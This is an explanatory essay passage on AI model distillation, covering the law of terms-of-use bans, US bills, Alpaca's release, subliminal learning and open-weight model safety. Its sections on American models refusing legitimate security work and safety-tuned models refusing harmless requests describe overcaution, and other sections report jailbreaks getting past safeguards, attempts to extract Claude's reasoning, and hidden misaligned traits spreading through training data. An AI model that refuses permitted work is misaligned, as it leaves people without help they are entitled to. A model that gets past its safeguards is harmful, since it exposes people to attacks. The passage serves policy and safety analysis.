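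Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think the clause would probably fail in an American court. They begin with copyright, which would be the strongest protection because it binds even people who never signed anything. The US Copyright Office does not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a human. It compares a user's prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and usually does not treat the user as the author. If anyone owns the copyright in a model's answer, it is more likely the user than the developer, and OpenAI has given up its claim anyway.

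The remaining protection is contract. Henderson and Lemley accept that most American courts would find a contract between an AI company and its users, since a visible link to the terms is usually enough. But contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, any state-law right that is equivalent to copyright. If OpenAI sued to stop someone from copying text that copyright doesn't protect, a judge might decide that the company was trying to create a private copyright and find the claim preempted.

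Courts disagree about whether federal copyright law overrides contract terms like these. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that it does not override an ordinary contract between two parties, because a breach claim requires proof of an agreement and an infringement claim does not. Many courts still follow that decision, but Henderson and Lemley see a recent movement the other way in the federal courts of the Second and Sixth Circuits, and "perhaps" the Ninth. The Ninth Circuit, the least certain of the three, matters most for OpenAI because its consumer terms specify California law and the courts of San Francisco, which are in that circuit.

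Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Once a user posts ChatGPT's answers online, a stranger can train a model on them without having promised OpenAI anything. The same is true of anyone without an OpenAI account who downloads Alpaca's 52,000 records. This is the most secure part of Henderson and Lemley's argument because it holds however judges resolve the dispute over preemption.

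Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to hold up less well in court than clauses against harmful uses. American courts generally let a company refuse a customer, but they are more suspicious when it accepts one on the condition that they not compete. In 2024 a court let a similar case proceed against LinkedIn, which was accused of giving better access to companies that signed noncompetition agreements.

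The accusations of 2026 involve fraudulent accounts and evasion of geographic limits, unlike the cases Henderson and Lemley had in mind. A rule against lying about who you are is not much like a copyright, so preemption would probably be a weaker defence against it. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that the federal laws on computer fraud and on bypassing technical protection would help AI companies much. An American company would also have to collect any damages from a defendant in China.

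OpenAI may be able to recover little from a customer who breaches its ban on using output to build competing models. Its May 2025 business contract lets it seek lost profits for such a breach, but no more than the customer paid it in the previous twelve months, unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI could prove neither, a project that spent as much on its models as Alpaca did would risk less than $500.

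AI companies could try to argue for a new form of intellectual property in a model's abilities, but they have not. The newsletter essay *distilling the arguments down*, published in June 2026, suggests that this is because winning that argument would make it harder for them to defend against the writers who are suing them. The companies would have to argue that something they own passes from a model's parameters into its answers. The writers similarly argue that the value of their books and articles passes from the training text into the parameters.

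### Enforcement and the bills in Congress

By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found account suspensions but no case of a model developer suing for damages or an injunction over its terms. The public record may be incomplete, since OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. The response in 2026 has been mainly technical and political. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes new defences at Anthropic, including one that stops users from altering conversation history to extract Claude's reasoning.

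Supporters of stronger protection argue that somebody has to pay for the research that others copy. Harrigan told Johnson that China can stay six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend, and then overtake them if their market falters. He offers no evidence for the percentages, but a company that cannot recover the cost of being first does have less reason to try. Harrigan's Democratic co-sponsor, George Whitesides, adds that each month of delay gives the United States time to build safeguards. Henderson and Lemley dislike no-compete clauses, but they concede that developers lose a tool against harmful uses if courts refuse to enforce terms of use in general.

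The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and Whitesides introduced in October 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on defending models against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers, which will not be easy. Even *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) defines distillation as something companies do with false accounts, which would exclude most of the research that uses the method.

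A tougher bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, has been before the House of Representatives since 15 April. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the State Department would have to identify and publicly list foreign entities that extract the abilities of closed American models. Those entities could then face financial sanctions and be added to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The government would not need to prove a breach of contract, so none of Henderson and Lemley's objections would block these penalties. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill. According to Zhou, the government had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

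### Thompson's proposal to ban the clause

In the same Stratechery article, Thompson instead wants Congress to declare that collecting data to train models is fair use, which needs no permission from copyright owners, and to bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. He thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop because it consists of asking a model questions, so these terms mainly restrain companies that comply with them. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that could lawfully learn from the Chinese model Kimi when building its own model, Inkling, but could not have used the outputs of GPT or Claude in the same way. If Kimi's makers had learned from Claude, Thinking Machines would have been learning from Claude indirectly.

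Thompson also asks who is being wronged, given that the leading labs trained their own models on text they took from the internet. OpenAI had faced the same charge of hypocrisy when it complained about DeepSeek in early 2025, and 404 Media ran the headline "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". Willison (2026) thought Thompson's plan would deal with the hypocrisy and could also help American open-weight models compete with Chinese ones. *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also welcomed his article.

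Anthropic took a different view in its statement on open-weight models that summer, which did not mention Thompson. Willison reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". His reasons were that authoritarian governments could get stronger models than America's and that people could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He added that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. These reasons do not rebut the charge of hypocrisy, but they could hold even if the charge is true, because any danger from copying Claude does not depend on how Anthropic obtained its training data.

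The charge is more damaging to a claim of ownership. A lab can reply that its answers contain its own engineering as well as other people's writing, but a newspaper can likewise point to its reporters' work. Thompson's position is at least consistent, since he would allow both kinds of copying. The authors and artists now suing AI companies would be among those harmed, because they would lose their claim over training and gain only access to better free models.

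His plan could also help Chinese labs, even if Congress limited the right to distil to American companies. If those companies published their models' weights, Chinese labs could download a model trained on Claude's answers and learn from it without opening fraudulent accounts.

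## What cheap replication does to safety

OpenAI's safeguards can stop a scammer only if the scammer can't easily get a similar model without them. Alpaca suggested that scammers might now be able to. If a few hundred dollars can turn a free base model into a capable assistant without OpenAI's safeguards, anyone whom OpenAI's model refuses can use a copy instead. In 2023, the weak point in this argument was the assumption that the copy would be capable.

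### What the recipe added to LLaMA

Most of Alpaca's knowledge came from LLaMA 7B, which had leaked ten days earlier, so a patient user could probably have got any dangerous explanation Alpaca gave from LLaMA instead. The recipe mainly made the model easier to use. That helps a spammer, who needs thousands of passable messages made to order, and Taori and colleagues themselves showed Alpaca writing fluent misinformation. Ease of use matters much less to someone planning a biological attack, because a model that scored 35% on MMLU had too little knowledge to help much.

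Open-weight models are far stronger in 2026, which makes the worry more serious, but Alpaca's recipe now matters less. Zhipu and Moonshot publish models that already follow instructions, so nobody has to spend $600 to get an assistant. Imitation adds to the danger only if training on transcripts from American models made these models more capable, and people still disagree about how much this training helped.

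### The case for publishing

The Stanford team accepted that publishing the recipe was risky because it would show everyone, "including bad actors", that such a model was feasible. The team thought this knowledge might also prompt work on defences, especially by academics, who could now examine an instruction-following model directly. It argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights added "minimal further risk" because the recipe was so simple to repeat.

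The argument about the data and code is mostly right, because a cost of $500 would not deter anyone with a serious plan. But collecting the data also required an OpenAI account, which OpenAI could close, and publishing the data removed that obstacle. The team revealed the recipe itself because it judged that researchers would gain more than abusers, but it did not estimate either gain. That decision is easier to defend because *Self-Instruct* was already public and LLaMA was easy to get, so another group would probably have combined them within weeks.

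The online demo used OpenAI's moderation filter and a watermark that let others detect, with some probability, that a text came from Alpaca. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the watermarking method in 2023. Before choosing each token, the software uses the preceding text to split the vocabulary into two lists, apparently at random, and makes the tokens on one list slightly more probable. A reader is unlikely to notice, but a program that applies the same rule can count the favoured tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, a 200-token text without the watermark will contain about 100 of them. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance.

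Both protections were part of the software that Stanford ran around the model, so people who followed the recipe did not get them. Taori and colleagues conceded that people could get around the protections once they had the weights or had trained their own models. They hoped instead to encourage good habits among developers. A few weeks later, the Google memo's author thought free models were making responsible release obsolete.

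Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction on 14 March 2023 was mainly about business. He argued that a company selling broad access to its model lets competitors nearly clone it without building their own fine-tuning data, as if they could copy a factory by seeing only its inputs and outputs. In a follow-up reposted by the website Lifeboat, he added that fine-tuning is comparatively easy and cheap to copy "if you have a new base comparable to the earlier base model". No free base model was comparable to OpenAI's in 2023, so his warning applies better to 2026 than it did to Alpaca.

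He predicted that if courts stopped competitors from selling a copied model, someone would put it on BitTorrent, where no company would be responsible for it. He also thought fine-tuning was the part that was easy to copy. A model's refusals come largely from that stage, so whoever repeats it decides how many refusals to include.

Defenders of open research can point to work that used Alpaca or its data. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied how Alpaca determined whether an amount of money fell between two limits, and found that it represented a yes-or-no answer for each limit and combined the two. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this with text-davinci-003, because the method requires reading and changing a model's internal values. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) made models much safer by mixing a few hundred examples of safe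 answers into 20,000 Alpaca records, though too many such examples made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Qi and colleagues (2023) used Alpaca's data, among other sets, to show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it to.

Bianchi's result partly answers the original worry, because it shows that a well-meaning developer can add basic safeguards almost as cheaply as Stanford added the ability to follow instructions. But it doesn't address developers who don't want safeguards.

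### Whether a student inherits its teacher's restraint

The Berkeley study of imitation also tested whether models trained on ChatGPT's output learned to avoid offensive text as ChatGPT does. The researchers gave the models the openings of texts that tend to lead to offensive continuations, then used a separate program to score what the models wrote. Models trained on more ChatGPT output produced less toxic text. Gudibande and colleagues explain that the models learned to decline as ChatGPT does, and they count this as a real benefit of copying its style.

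In February 2026, Anthropic took the opposite view when writing about the Chinese labs. It said that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as developing bioweapons, but it reported no test of this.

Both can be right, because a student model learns mostly from what its training examples contain. Berkeley used a broad mix of conversations, which would have included some requests that ChatGPT refused. The labs that Anthropic accused concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and solved programming problems contain very few refusals. Low toxicity is also a much easier standard to meet than the one Anthropic had in mind, since a model can be polite while it helps someone attack a power station. Some of a commercial model's protections, such as account bans, are outside the model, so a student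 can't learn them from transcripts.

The developer of a student model can also choose which restrictions to teach it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to teach its own models the restrictions it wanted, whether or not they also learned Anthropic's.

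Even choosing the examples carefully may not give a developer full control. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They repeated the experiment using numbers from a model trained to behave badly, and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, which the original model never did.

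The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same base model, or from nearly identical ones. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a small change d to its parameters, and J is the matrix that describes how the base model's outputs respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If the student starts from the same base model and takes a small training step to match the teacher's outputs, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative. So the step never moves the student away from the change that gave the teacher its preference for owls, even if the training text is only numbers. If the student starts from a different base model, its own J replaces one of the two in the product, which can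 then be negative.

Alpaca did not meet this condition, since its teacher came from OpenAI and its base model from Meta. A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers wouldn't meet it either. Open models that learned to call themselves GPT or Claude didn't need to meet it, since they trained on ordinary prose, which can reveal a teacher's style. The condition does hold when developers fine-tune an open-weight model on text from another version of the same model. A hidden fault in a popular model could spread this way, and reading the training data would not reveal it.

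### The safeguards of open-weight models

Tests of leading open-weight models have mostly found weak safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safeguards). American models complied with 8%.

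Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did somewhat better. CAISI (2026) judged that it may be more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, although it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models and would help develop cyberattacks. But according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

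In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

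Anthropic's researchers were harsher about Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the tests, but the government results support the same conclusion. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Its skill at hacking was therefore not just a by-product of copying, and ending distillation completely would not have prevented that training.

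A test of refusals shows how easily a casual user can get harmful help, but it is a poor guide to what a determined user can get, because people who run a downloaded model can remove its safeguards. The developer can't watch what they do or withdraw their copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The current gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before a new ability becomes available without the same safeguards. Price is no obstacle either, since one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

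If refusals can't survive release, a developer can try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the environments used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. Its stated aim was not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

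| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it, so by this measure Moonshot kept to its aim. But they removed only 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement over K3. Much of the rest presumably came from general coding ability, since repairing a program takes much of the same skill as breaking it. Removing more would make the model worse at the work Moonshot's customers want.

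Defenders need the same skill. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Hugging Face's security team had turned to GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol refused its author's security requests, including one to scan software called OpenWorker. Better ways of recognising legitimate users would weaken this argument for open models, but a small organisation may find it hard to prove that it is legitimate.

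Nathan Lambert, who has defended open models, reopened the question after a run of critical software vulnerabilities was disclosed in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he described that month as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though he also thought reports of overstretched security teams looked like "the system working". The number of disclosures can't settle the question, because it would also rise if defenders were using AI to find flaws before attackers did.
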